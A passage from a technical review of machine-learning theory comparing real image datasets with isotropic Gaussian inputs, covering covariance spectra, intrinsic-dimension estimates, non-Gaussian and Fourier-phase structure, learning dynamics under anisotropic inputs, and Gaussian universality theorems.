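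Many practitioners train with Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. This breaks the rotational symmetry by singling out the coordinate axes, but the learner still does not depend on the order of the pixels. Li and colleagues give a weaker bound for this case. In their task, exactly two pixels in a row of d are white, and the learner must tell whether they are adjacent or have one pixel between them. A learner that does not depend on pixel order needs at least d/10 examples (about 78 at d = 784) to reach an average error of 25%. A convolutional network finds a perfect rule from nine examples with 99% probability.

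They also tested the advantage of convolution on real images. The inputs had the shape of CIFAR-10 images, and the label recorded whether the first colour channel had a larger sum of squares than the second. Convolutional networks outperformed dense ones on independent Gaussian pixels and kept a sizeable lead when CIFAR-10 photographs replaced the noise. Because the labels still came from a quadratic rule like the one in the theorem, the experiment does not measure how much of convolution's advantage on ordinary object recognition has the same cause.

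## Measured differences between image sets and Gaussian data

Unlike isotropic Gaussian data, images vary more in some directions than in others, and the eigenvalues of the pixel covariance measure this variation. Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, computed these eigenvalues for several image sets, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. In every set, after about ten large eigenvalues, the i-th eigenvalue falls roughly as i^(−1−α), with α between 0 and ½, until the spectrum cuts off.

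For Fashion-MNIST, α is about ¼, so the hundredth eigenvalue is about 18 times smaller than the tenth. For isotropic Gaussian data, the eigenvalues are all equal, so α = −1. When Levi and Oz added more and more Gaussian noise to Fashion-MNIST, α fell from about ¼ to −1.

### How many directions carry the variance

The principal components of a dataset are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. The first 87 or so account for 90% of the variance of MNIST's raw pixels, whereas isotropic data of the same dimension would require 706. Preprocessing that rescales each pixel to unit variance raises the MNIST count, because rarely inked pixels near the border then contribute as much variance as central ones.

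The participation ratio, (Tr Σ)²/Tr(Σ²), is the square of the sum of Σ's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It doesn't require a variance cutoff such as 90%. For eigenvalues 6, 2, 1 and 1, the ratio is 10²/(36 + 4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 2.4, while reaching 90% of the variance takes three components. Four equal eigenvalues would give 4, and isotropic data in 784 dimensions give 784.

*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* reports a participation ratio of about 9 for CIFAR-5m, a set of over five million synthetic images modelled on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image. With a ratio this low, the data are not confined to a thin shell the way isotropic inputs are. For Gaussian data, the standard deviation of the squared length divided by its mean is √(2/participation ratio), which is 5% for isotropic data in 784 dimensions and 47% for data with a participation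 ratio of 9.

### A Gaussian model of the bulk

Levi and Oz also generated correlated Gaussian data from a matrix whose entries depend only on the distance between two coordinates. With a suitable exponent, this model reproduced the slope and density of the eigenvalues beyond the first ten or so for Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It does not account for the largest eigenvalues, which carry much of the variance.

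They then compared the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. The ratio of the smaller to the larger of two adjacent gaps averages about 0.54 in large random symmetric matrices and about 0.39 when the eigenvalues are independent. Image sets matched the 0.54 average once the number of images reached roughly the number of pixels. Isotropic Gaussian data also matched it, so this test cannot distinguish the two kinds of data.

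The covariance matrix of a dataset cannot be used to tell whether the data are Gaussian, because there is always a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. A single exponent describes most of the covariance spectrum, which gives theorists a simple covariance to calculate with. Levi and Oz acknowledge that their analysis does not capture the full statistics of the images.

### How nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension work

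The participation ratio counts directions in a flat space, while the intrinsic dimension, m, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a curved surface. For example, a circle has a participation ratio of 2 and an intrinsic dimension of 1.

If data of intrinsic dimension m have roughly constant density around a point, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as rᵐ. When m is large, most of these neighbours lie at distances close to r. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator divides the distance to the second neighbour by the distance to the first. This ratio exceeds t with probability t⁻ᵐ, so its median is 2 for m = 1, about 1.05 for m = 14 and about 1.0009 for m = 784. The estimator returns the m that best fits the observed ratios.

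Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, use k neighbours instead of two. They average ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) over all j below k and over all images, where Tⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, and estimate the dimension as the inverse of this average. For a single image with neighbours at distances 10, 10.5 and 11, the average of ln(11/10) and ln(11/10.5) is 0.071, so the estimate is about 14.1.

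With k between 3 and 20, the estimated dimension was 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. Goldt and colleagues cite an estimate of about 14 for MNIST, also based on the neighbourhoods of images. The estimates for CIFAR-10 exceed the participation ratio of its synthetic counterpart because low-variance directions add little to that ratio but still separate close neighbours.

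### How far the estimates disagree

Pope and colleagues also estimated intrinsic dimension with three other methods, which gave 7, 15 and 25 for MNIST, and 7, 11 and 96 for CIFAR-10. The two-nearest-neighbour method gave a higher value for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to MNIST's images of the digit 1. Seven gave values from 8 to 15, and the eighth gave 85. The estimators were also applied to photographs of a sculpted face in which only the camera position and the lighting vary, so the dimension should be three. The eighth estimator gave 26 and the others gave 3.5 to 10. Its 85 for MNIST therefore deserves little weight, but some of the other estimators were also far from three on the face photographs.

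Tests on data of known dimension show that dimension estimates can be too high or too low. Pope and colleagues added noise from a 256-dimensional cube to CIFAR-10, which gave the data at least 256 dimensions, but their estimates were only 20 to 28. One reason is sample size, since halving the distance between neighbours in m dimensions takes 2ᵐ times as many points, or about 16,000 times as many for m = 14. Real datasets have far too few points to do this.

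Noise can also inflate estimates of intrinsic dimension. *eDCF* (Gupta, Nagarsekar and Shah, 2025) notes that this happens at very fine scales, while coarser scales give lower, more stable values. In a calibration test from *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), the two-nearest-neighbour estimator gave a dimension of 18.7 for a one-dimensional shape, using 500 noisy samples in 32 dimensions. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) calls the estimation task partly ill-defined because noisy points spread through the whole pixel space.

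Differences in contrast cause another error in estimates of intrinsic dimension. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) isolates this error by multiplying each 70-dimensional standard Gaussian vector by its own random amplitude. DANCo, an estimator that uses both the distances and the angles between neighbours, then gave a dimension of 22.8. Dividing the amplitudes out again raised the estimate to 71.9. Low-amplitude points lie close to all the others, so they appear too often as neighbours and distort the angles. For ImageNet's koala photographs, putting all images on the same brightness and contrast scale raised the DANCo estimate from 25 to 72.

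Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, estimated the dimension differently, using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Near the surface, the model removes noise in a direction that points back towards the surface and is roughly perpendicular to it. Subtracting the number of independent perpendicular directions from 784, the number of pixels, gives the surface's dimension. Their estimates ranged from 66 to 120 for the ten MNIST digits, and from 125 for sneakers to 596 for pullovers in Fashion-MNIST.

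| Source and method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues, k nearest neighbours, whole sets | 7–13 | – | 13–26 | 26–43 |
| Pope and colleagues, three other estimators, whole sets | 7–25 | – | 7–96 | – |
| Huang and colleagues, five estimators, two raw classes per set | 12–20 | – | 16–34 | 21–59 |
| Kiani and colleagues, diffusion model, single classes | 66–120 | 125–596 | – | – |

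All the estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension are far below 784, and most methods put MNIST below CIFAR-10. The specific estimate of 14 is much less certain than these two findings. Nearest-neighbour methods give that figure at the typical distance between MNIST images. A theorem with the intrinsic dimension in an exponent would give very different predictions for 14 and 100.

### Structure that the covariance misses

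In MNIST, 67 of the 784 pixels are blank in all 60,000 training images. These pixels would also be constant in Gaussian data with MNIST's covariance. But the covariance is a much poorer description of the neighbouring pixels, which only a few digits reach. If a pixel is inked in 1% of images and blank in the rest, its kurtosis is about 98, compared with 3 for any normal variable. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance.

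A principal component is a weighted sum of many pixels, so its distribution tends to be closer to normal than a single pixel's. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* plots the distributions of the first four components for several datasets. They are fairly close to normal for CIFAR-10, less so for SVHN (photographed house numbers), and least so for MNIST. MNIST is the simplest of the three, so perhaps fewer independent sources of variation contribute to each sum. The paper's Gaussian-based predictions become less accurate in the same order.

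This test is limited because it covers four directions and relies on histograms, and the paper does not define "Gaussian enough". Even exactly normal components would not guarantee that the data are jointly Gaussian. If z is standard normal and s is a random sign, then z and sz are both normal and uncorrelated, yet they always have the same magnitude.

Labelled images also depart from a Gaussian because they form clusters, while a Gaussian density has a single peak. For example, two equally common normal clusters centred at −2 and +2, each with variance 1, have a combined variance of 5 and an average fourth power of 16 + 24 + 3 = 43. Their kurtosis is therefore 43/25 = 1.72, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. MNIST has ten digit classes, and Kiani and colleagues found that their dimensions differ, which suggests that the clusters differ in shape as well as position.

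Photographs are non-Gaussian even without class labels. Batterman and Woodward's *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* reviews work from the 1990s by Ruderman and Bialek, who photographed woodland in New Jersey. The contrast of single pixels was not normally distributed. If the pixels had been independent, averages over 32 × 32 blocks would have been nearly normal, but their distribution kept the same non-normal shape. Ruderman traced the long-range dependence between pixels to objects, which appear at many sizes and whose pixels tend to have similar brightness.

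Much of this structure is in the Fourier phases. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. The power spectrum lists the squared amplitudes. If all positions in the images are statistically alike, the covariance depends only on the average power spectrum and not on the phases. For example, a single bright pixel has a flat power spectrum, and white noise has one on average. The waves that make up the bright pixel all have a crest at that pixel, whereas those in the noise have random phases. Edges also need aligned phases, so randomising the phases of a photograph turns it into a cloudy texture with the same power spectrum.

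Image sets with very different distributions of pixel values can have nearly the same spectrum. The spectrum of Ruderman's photographs fell with spatial frequency k as 1/k^1.81. After Ruderman reduced every pixel to either black or white, the exponent was 1.80.

Batterman and Woodward argue that classifying images requires correlations among three or more pixels. They also cite Levi and Oz's power laws as evidence of these higher-order correlations, but correlated Gaussian data have the same power laws, so the contrast measurements are much better evidence. Finding higher-order correlations also doesn't prove that a classifier needs them. Pooling two Gaussian classes with different means produces higher-order correlations, even though a mean and covariance completely describe each class.

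### What whitening removes

Whitening projects the data onto the principal components and divides each projection by its standard deviation. The result is z = Γ^(−1/2)Uᵀx, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and Γ is the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues. The covariance of z is the identity matrix, so the whitened data has the same variance in every direction.

Whitening cannot make the data Gaussian, because it is linear. If the whitened data z were Gaussian, applying the inverse linear map would give Gaussian images, but the original images were not Gaussian. In the example with two clusters, whitening divides every value by √5. The centres move to about ±0.89 and the standard deviation within each cluster falls to 0.45, but there are still two peaks and the kurtosis is still 1.72. In more dimensions, the distribution along the line joining the two centres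 still differs from the distribution in other directions. Whitened images are therefore isotropic only in their covariance, and rotating them would still change their distribution.

Even full rotational symmetry would not make a dataset Gaussian. Huang and colleagues' Gaussian vectors with random amplitudes have the same distribution after any rotation, but their lengths vary too much for the data to be Gaussian.

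An invertible linear map also leaves the true intrinsic dimension unchanged, although it can alter the estimates by changing which points are neighbours. Fully whitening MNIST requires first dropping the constant pixels, which have zero variance, and it magnifies noise in directions where the images hardly vary. A milder version replaces each eigenvalue λ by λ/(1 + ω²λ), which mainly shrinks the largest ones. With ω² = 0.005, eigenvalues of 1,000 and 10 become about 167 and 9.5. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* reports participation ratios of about 21 for SVHN and 40 for ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, after applying this step and rescaling every image to the same length.

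### Why the measurements do not settle transfer

Only the comparisons between classes use the labels, and none of these measurements involves a learner. The same departure from isotropic Gaussian data can affect learning in one setting and not in another. In least squares with more examples than dimensions, the excess error is the same for any invertible covariance, so a participation ratio of 9 does not increase it. With fewer examples than dimensions, the covariance does affect the error.

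Pope and colleagues tested the role of intrinsic dimension by training a convolutional network to distinguish two dog breeds in artificial images. They varied the number of free inputs to the image generator from 16 to 128. With more free inputs, the network needed more training images to reach a given error. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side had little effect, so the pixel count d was a poor guide to the number of examples this network needed. Real image sets with higher estimated dimension also mostly needed more training images, but the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 was smaller than their estimated dimensions suggested.

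Learning can be hard even when the data have low intrinsic dimension. Kiani and colleagues construct smooth one-dimensional curves that wind through exponentially many corners of the pixel cube. On inputs from such a curve, a broad class of algorithms that includes gradient descent can need exponentially many queries to learn a network with one hidden layer. The paper also proves that learning is feasible if a moderate number of samples covers the data surface well, but leaves open whether real images meet this condition.

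## Theory with structured inputs and the isotropic results it changes

Theorists study how departures from isotropy affect learning by adding one kind of structure to the inputs and solving the training problem again. The simplest addition is a spike, one direction with larger variance than the rest. The covariance is then Σ = I + ρμμᵀ, where the unit vector μ is the spike's direction and ρ is its size. The variance is 1 + ρ along μ and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so the inputs are isotropic when ρ = 0. The effect of a spike depends heavily on its overlap A with the target, defined as the inner product of μ and the unit vector that determines the labels.

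### Linear networks learn in two stages

Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics and Generalization*, train a two-layer linear network on labels y = β·x, where β has length 1. The weights start very small, so the output is initially close to zero, and gradient descent moves the network along the average of yx, which equals Σβ, where Σ is the input covariance. For isotropic inputs, Σβ = β, so the network is aligned with β from the beginning and training only has to increase the size of its weights. The loss stays flat while the weights are tiny and then drops once.

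With a spike, Σβ = β + ρAμ. For ρ = 20 and A = 0.3, this vector is β + 6μ, which lies 64 degrees from β and 9 degrees from μ. The network's weights first grow along this vector until rescaling them can no longer lower the error, which leaves 29% of the label variance unexplained. In a second stage, the weights turn towards β and the remaining error disappears.

The speed of the first stage is proportional to the length of Σβ, which is 6.4 in this example and 1 for isotropic inputs. The second stage depends on the variance along the direction the network has not yet learned, which is only about 1.4. The spike therefore produces an early, steep drop in the loss followed by a slower decline. If A is 0 or 1, Σβ is parallel to β and there is no second stage. In simulations with 30 inputs, 50 hidden units and 10,000 examples, the weights closely followed the predicted path.

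A spike also changes the final error when there are fewer examples than dimensions. For isotropic inputs without label noise, the shortest exact fit has an error of 1 − n/d. Watanabe and colleagues find that with a spike this becomes

error = (1 − n/d) [1 − A² + A²(1 + ρ)/(1 + ρn/d)²].

When d = 3n, the isotropic error is 67% of the label variance. Adding a spike of size 20 does not change this error if the spike is perpendicular to the target, but the error falls to 22% when A = 0.3 and to about 1% when A = 1. A small weight along a high-variance direction has a large effect on the output, so a method that favors short weight vectors easily recovers the part of the target along that direction.

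### Sample counts for single-index targets

When inputs are isotropic, the information exponent k of the link function φ determines how many samples gradient descent needs to learn a single-index target φ(θ*·x). *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives this number for a fixed training set of n examples by comparing the signal and noise in the gradient. Let m be the initial correlation between the student's projection w·x and the teacher's projection θ*·x. The signal is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹ and the sampling noise is about √(d/n), so the signal exceeds the noise once n is about d/m²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. For isotropic inputs, m is about 1/√d, which gives dᵏ examples. This is a factor of d more than for online training, because the proof controls the noise in every direction at once.

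A spike along the target increases m. A random weight vector still overlaps with the target by only about 1/√d, but the extra variance amplifies that component. For d = 784 and a spike of size 207, m rises from 0.036 to about 0.46.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues cover other cases by letting the size of the spike and its overlap with the target vary as powers of d. They also consider preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the sample covariance so that low-variance directions are learned as fast as high-variance ones. Without preconditioning, the count is multiplied by the square of the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance. For k = 4, their formulas give the following counts, up to logarithmic factors.

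| Spike size ρ | Overlap A with the target | Sufficient examples | With preconditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (isotropic) | – | d⁴ | d⁴ |
| d^0.8 | 1 | d^3.2 | d^1.6 |
| d^0.6 | d^−0.4 | d⁴ | d^2.8 |
| d^0.4 | d^−0.5 (random direction) | d^4.8 | d⁴ |

An aligned spike lowers the count, and a large enough one makes it almost independent of k. Without preconditioning, a spike in a random direction raises the count. These figures are upper bounds, so the last row shows a worse guarantee, but learning itself may not be harder.

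The table assumes that the network divides w·x by its standard deviation, much as batch normalisation does. The usual isotropic analyses instead keep w at length 1, which can fail when there is a spike. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that for k > 2 and a moderate spike pointing exactly along the target, a ReLU unit trained with w at length 1 typically never gets an overlap much above 1/√d, even with unlimited data. For k = 3, "moderate" means up to about √d, which is 28 for 784 pixels.

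The failure comes from the average squared prediction, which is one term in the squared loss. For isotropic inputs and weights of length 1, this term is harmless because it is the same for every direction of w. When the inputs have a spike along the target, turning w towards the target increases the variance of w·x and so increases this term. Near the start of training, this penalty outweighs the small gain in correlation with the labels and pushes w back. Dividing w·x by its standard deviation removes the penalty.

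Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which lets the length of w change, can succeed without estimating the covariance. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (Braun, Minh and Imaizumi, 2025) proves this for a single ReLU unit with online training. The proof uses the correlation loss, which has no term for the squared prediction, so the result does not contradict the failure above.

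For k ≥ 3, slightly more than R/m²⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ examples are enough, where R is the total variance of the inputs divided by their variance along the target. For isotropic inputs, R = d and m² is about 1/d, which gives the familiar dᵏ⁻¹. But if 784 coordinates have variances 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the total variance is 1.64. If the target lies mostly along the first few coordinates, R stays small however many coordinates are added. The theorem requires the variance along the target to be a substantial fraction of the largest variance. A lower bound of similar form supports the result for typical target directions, but it depends on k differently from the upper bound and does not cover inputs whose variances fall steeply.

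*Learning in the Presence of Low-dimensional Structure* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2023) studies how large an aligned spike, of size ρ, must be for learning from a number of examples proportional to d. Under isotropic inputs, a network that takes one gradient step on its first layer can learn from that many examples only when k = 1. With a spike, the gradient's component along the target is about √ρ·(ρ/d)⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ᐟ², while the noise stays at a constant level. This component is large enough once ρ is well above d^(1−1/k). At d = 784, ignoring constants, that threshold is 28 for k = 2 and 85 for k = 3.

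Kernel methods need a spike of about d^(1−1/p), where p is the degree of the link function. Since k is never larger than p, the network never needs a larger spike than kernel methods do. For the link z³, with k = 1 and p = 3, the spike the network needs does not grow with d. Wu's *Feature learning in two-layer neural networks under structured data* calls perfect alignment an ideal setting, because one could also solve the problem by finding the top principal component and fitting a curve along it.

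Large variance in the inputs can have a similar effect to a large learning rate. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks After One Gradient Step* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) studies inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, each with its own few directions of unusually large variance. After one gradient step on the first layer, the network has the same training and test errors as a polynomial model. The degree of the polynomial depends on the product of the learning rate and the largest eigenvalue of the covariance. With isotropic inputs, only the learning rate can raise the degree. The main theorem assumes that all the clusters have the same centre, so it covers differences in shape but not differences in the average image, such as those between 0s and 1s.

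### Phase retrieval with many unequal variances

Image data has many different variances across directions, not one spike. Researchers have worked out this case for phase retrieval, the single-index problem with link function z² and information exponent 2. With isotropic inputs, two order parameters describe training: the overlap w·w* between the student weights w and the teacher weights w*, and the squared length of w.

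Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, give the inputs variances proportional to i⁻ᵃ, with a > 1. The average loss still depends on only two numbers, u = wᵀΣw* and s = wᵀΣw. If the teacher's projection has variance 1, the loss is 3s² + 3 − 4u² − 2s, which is zero at u = s = 1. But the rates of change of u and s involve a chain of overlaps with higher powers of Σ. Yoshida and Okada closed the same kind of chain with one set of overlaps for each distinct eigenvalue. Here all d eigenvalues are distinct, so the system becomes an infinite hierarchy as d grows. The paper rewrites this system as a single equation for u that depends on u's past values, which makes it tractable.

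Training has three stages. At first, u grows exponentially and reaches a fixed size in a time of order log d, or sooner for steeper spectra. Then u and s approach 1. With isotropic inputs, each halving of the remaining distance takes about the same time. With power-law variances of exponent a, the time needed to get within ε of 1 is at most of order ε^(−2a/(a−1)), up to a logarithmic factor. Halving ε multiplies this bound by about 16 for a = 2, and by about 1,000 for a = 1.25, the exponent that Levi and Oz measured for Fashion-MNIST.

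In the last stage, the student learns the weights in the low-variance directions. Each weight approaches its target at a rate proportional to the variance of its input. For d = 1,000 and a = 2, the last weight takes a million times as long as the first. Predictions are already good before this stage because low-variance inputs contribute little to the output, but the mean squared error of the weights has hardly changed. The slow stage therefore matters much more for reconstructing a signal than for predicting labels. The theorem describes gradient descent in continuous time with unlimited data, so it gives training times, not sample counts.

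High-variance directions slow learning when they are unrelated to the labels. *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (Braun, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies phase retrieval on inputs with a spike, a direction with extra variance ρ, perpendicular to the target. While the student's output is small, the average of y·xxᵀ determines how fast its weights grow in each direction. This average is 3 along the target, 1 + ρ along the spike and 1 in every other direction. With isotropic inputs, the weights grow fastest along the target, but when ρ > 2 they grow faster along the spike.

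The student then spends early training on a useless direction. Training also needs a smaller learning rate to remain stable, which further delays alignment with the target. The delay depends on the optimiser. Spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of the Muon optimiser, makes equally strong updates in all the directions in which the gradient matrix acts. The target, spike and remaining directions then grow at the same pace, and the first stage ends after a number of steps that does not increase with d. In simulations, the advantage over ordinary gradient descent persisted with power-law variances and finite samples.

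### Learning from Fourier phases

All the inputs so far are Gaussian or mixtures of Gaussians. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) analyses two classes of inputs that differ only in their higher-order statistics. The classes differ in their Fourier phases, which do not affect the covariance when all positions in the images are statistically alike.

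The first experiment tested whether a network classifies photographs by their Fourier amplitudes or phases. A dense two-layer network with 30 hidden units was trained to distinguish 16 × 16 pixel patches of cotton photographs from patches of lace photographs. In a second test set, the phases of the two classes were swapped and the amplitudes left in place. Early in training, the network did about equally well on both test sets, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped images than on the originals, so it had begun to use the phases.

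In the theory, one class is Gaussian noise of N pixels, whose phases are independent and uniformly distributed. The other class is the same noise with the phase φ of one frequency changed to φ + ε sin φ + U, where ε sets the strength of the change and U is a random multiple of a quarter-turn. The term ε sin φ makes some phases more common than others, and on its own would also change the covariance. The random quarter-turns prevent this by cancelling the averages of the first, second and third powers of the wave. They leave the fourth power intact because four quarter-turns make a full turn. The two classes therefore have the same mean and covariance, and first differ in their fourth-order statistics.

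Suppose the noise is isotropic and the student is a single unit trained online with the correlation loss. The classes differ only along two directions, the cosine and sine waves of the altered frequency. Near the start of training, the loss depends on the fourth powers of the student's overlaps with these waves, so the information exponent is 4. Ricci and colleagues prove that the student finds neither direction when the number of examples is much smaller than N³, and finds both when it is much larger than N³ log² N. For a 16 × 16 patch, N = 256 and N³ is about 17 million. In simulations with N = 100, the student found the directions when the number of examples was proportional to N³, but not when it was proportional to N or N².

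The cotton and lace network began to use phases soon after it began to use amplitudes, without the long delay that this theorem suggests. To find out why, Ricci and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the textures:

- the original patches;
- patches with every Fourier amplitude set to 1, so that the spectrum is flat and only the phases differ between images;
- patches in which lace has the amplitudes of cotton, so that the spectrum is natural but does not help to tell the classes apart.

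Learning started much later with flat amplitudes than on the original patches. It started much earlier with shared natural amplitudes than with flat ones, although in both cases the network could distinguish the classes only by their phases. The comparison used patches of 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels.

The same pattern appeared in ResNet-18, a deep convolutional network, so the effect is not specific to dense networks. On ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes such as dogs, cars and boats, flattening the amplitudes delayed learning, and giving all images the average amplitudes sped it up again. Results were similar on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with both stochastic gradient descent and Adam.

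These experiments support the direction of the effect but do not test the N³ rate, under which doubling the side of a patch would multiply the required number of examples by 64. They measure when learning starts and do not fit a growth rate. Setting every amplitude to 1 is also a stronger change than making the inputs isotropic, because the amplitudes of isotropic noise are equal only on average and vary from one image to the next.

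Ricci and colleagues attribute the speed-up to the variance λ of the altered frequency. In the loss, λ² multiplies the fourth powers of the overlaps. Each overlap starts at about 1/√N, so the useful term is about λ²/N². This term is 1/N² for isotropic inputs, where λ = 1, but becomes 1/N if λ is about √N, the same as for a target with information exponent 2. The expected number of examples then falls from N³ to roughly N log N, or from 17 million to about 1,400 for N = 256, ignoring constants.

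This nearly linear count is a conjecture, while the N³ result is a theorem. The derivation computes the average drift of the weights but not all the random fluctuations around it. It also replaces the power-law spectrum with a few large variances and sets the rest to 1, and it requires the altered frequency to have one of the large variances. A phase signal at a high frequency, where natural images have little variance, would not get this boost.

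A simulation with N = 300 and six high-variance frequencies illustrates the mechanism. The student aligned with all six after about 100,000 examples, then dropped the five that do not help with classification and converged on the altered one within N³ (27 million) examples. The loss began to fall only after about a million examples. The nearly linear count thus applies to the first noticeable overlap with the useful directions, and full learning took much longer.

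The high-variance directions that do not help with classification are harmless here because the useful direction also has high variance. In the phase-retrieval model with a perpendicular spike, the target direction has a variance of only 1, so the spike interferes with learning it.

The result also complicates the common practice of whitening images before comparing them with isotropic theory. *A prism hierarchy*, for example, tests its predictions on whitened CIFAR-10 images. Good agreement there is evidence that the remaining non-Gaussian structure does little to reduce the formula's accuracy, but it is not evidence about the original images, on which networks may learn much faster.

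### Two sources of power-law learning curves

In many neural network experiments, the test error falls as a power of the number of examples. In isotropic linear regression without noise, the error instead falls linearly and reaches zero at n = d.

Unequal variances can produce a power law. Suppose that the i-th eigenvalue of the covariance is i^(−1−α), that the target has the same weight in every eigenvector, and that n examples teach the learner the first n directions and nothing about the others. The error is then the variance in the directions that remain:

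error ≈ Σ_{i>n} i^(−1−α) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ x^(−1−α) dx = n^(−α)/α.

Halving the error takes four times as many examples when α = ½ and 16 times as many when α = ¼, the value for Fashion-MNIST.

The sharp cutoff at n is a simplification, but the exact formula for linear regression gives the same exponent. For the unpenalised fit, Watanabe and colleagues express this formula using a threshold κ, chosen so that the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) over all directions equals n. The share of the error that remains in direction i is proportional to (κ/(κ + λᵢ))². This factor is 0.008 when λᵢ is ten times κ and 0.83 when it is a tenth of κ, so the fit removes most of the error in directions with eigenvalues well above κ and little in those well below it. For power-law eigenvalues, κ is proportional to n^(−1−α), the size of the n-th eigenvalue, and summing the remaining errors again gives n^(−α).

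The exponent also depends on the labels. If the squared target weights fall as i^(−δ), the terms in the sum become i^(−1−α−δ) and the error falls as n^(−α−δ), provided δ is not too large. So a target that depends mostly on high-variance directions is easier to learn, and predicting the exponent from the covariance requires an assumption about how the target is spread over the eigenvectors.

The finite number of pixels also distorts the curve on a small benchmark. With 784 directions, the sum stops at 784 and the error is proportional to n^(−α) − 784^(−α). For α = ¼, going from 78 to 392 examples reduces the error to 24% of its earlier value, compared with 67% under a pure power law. A linear model on MNIST-sized images should therefore not show a clean power law over this range, even if the eigenvalues follow one exactly. Kernel methods and neural networks can use nonlinear combinations of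 pixels, so they have many more directions to learn.

A rival explanation keeps the inputs isotropic and puts the power law in the teacher. Ricci and colleagues cite three works from 2025 for this approach, including *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* by Ren and colleagues. The teacher is a two-layer network whose second-layer weights fall as a power law. For example, it could be a sum of single-index terms along perpendicular directions, in which the j-th term has weight 1/j. The gradient for each term is proportional to its weight, so the student learns the large terms first. Once it has learned the first J terms, the error is about the sum of 1/j² over the rest, which is close to 1/J. If learning term j takes a time proportional to j, the error falls as one over the training time. The error from each term may plateau and then drop suddenly, but the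 sum of many such drops at different times looks smooth.

Both accounts add up the contributions of components that the learner has not yet found, so a power-law curve cannot show which is right. Equalising the variances of the inputs and applying the same label rule to the new inputs would remove the first account's source of small eigenvalues but would not affect the second account. The flattening experiments on textures, ImageNet and CIFAR-100 show that the input spectrum affects when learning starts, which the second account leaves out, but they do not measure the exponent of the learning curve. There could also be power laws in both the covariance of images and the rule that generates their labels.

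## Theorems on when non-Gaussian inputs give Gaussian errors

Most solvable models with structured inputs are still Gaussian, and images are not. But a formula derived for Gaussian inputs can give the right error on other data. To find out when it does, theorists compare a learner's error on a dataset with its error on the dataset's Gaussian surrogate, artificial Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. If the two errors agree in the high-dimensional limit, this is called Gaussian universality.

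### Why projections are often close to normal

The projection w·x that a linear model uses is a sum of d terms. By the central limit theorem, this sum is close to normal if the coordinates are independent and no small group of terms dominates. Suppose each coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability and w has length 1. The kurtosis of w·x is then 3 − 2Σwᵢ⁴, compared with 3 for a normal variable. Equal weights on 784 coordinates give 2.997. If one coordinate accounts for half the squared length of w and the others share the rest evenly, the kurtosis is about 2.5. If w has only one nonzero coordinate, the projection is +1 or −1 and the kurtosis is 1.

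*Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Saeed and Montanari, 2022) calls a set of weight vectors a domain of Gaussianity if w·x is close to normal for every w in the set. If the input x has independent coordinates, one such set contains the vectors of bounded length whose largest weight shrinks to zero as the dimension d grows.

They give two examples of failure. In one, the inputs are the ±1 vectors above, and the loss is zero when w·x is exactly +1 or −1 and positive otherwise. A weight vector with a 1 in one coordinate and 0 in the rest then has zero training loss on any number of examples. With Gaussian inputs and enough examples per dimension, no weight vector of length 1 has training loss close to zero. Independent coordinates therefore don't guarantee universality when the loss favors weights that single out a few of them.

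In the other example, each input has one non-zero coordinate, equal to +√d or −√d, and every weight must be +1/√d or −1/√d. The average of |w·x| is always 1, whereas for Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance it can fall to 0.80 or less. The weights are spread as evenly as possible, so the failure comes from the strong dependence between coordinates.

Random amplitudes, like the differences in contrast between photographs, also make the coordinates dependent. Multiplying each Gaussian input by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, gives every projection a kurtosis of about 4.9. Adding more coordinates doesn't make the projections more Gaussian, because all the terms in the sum share one amplitude.

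### Replacing the examples one at a time

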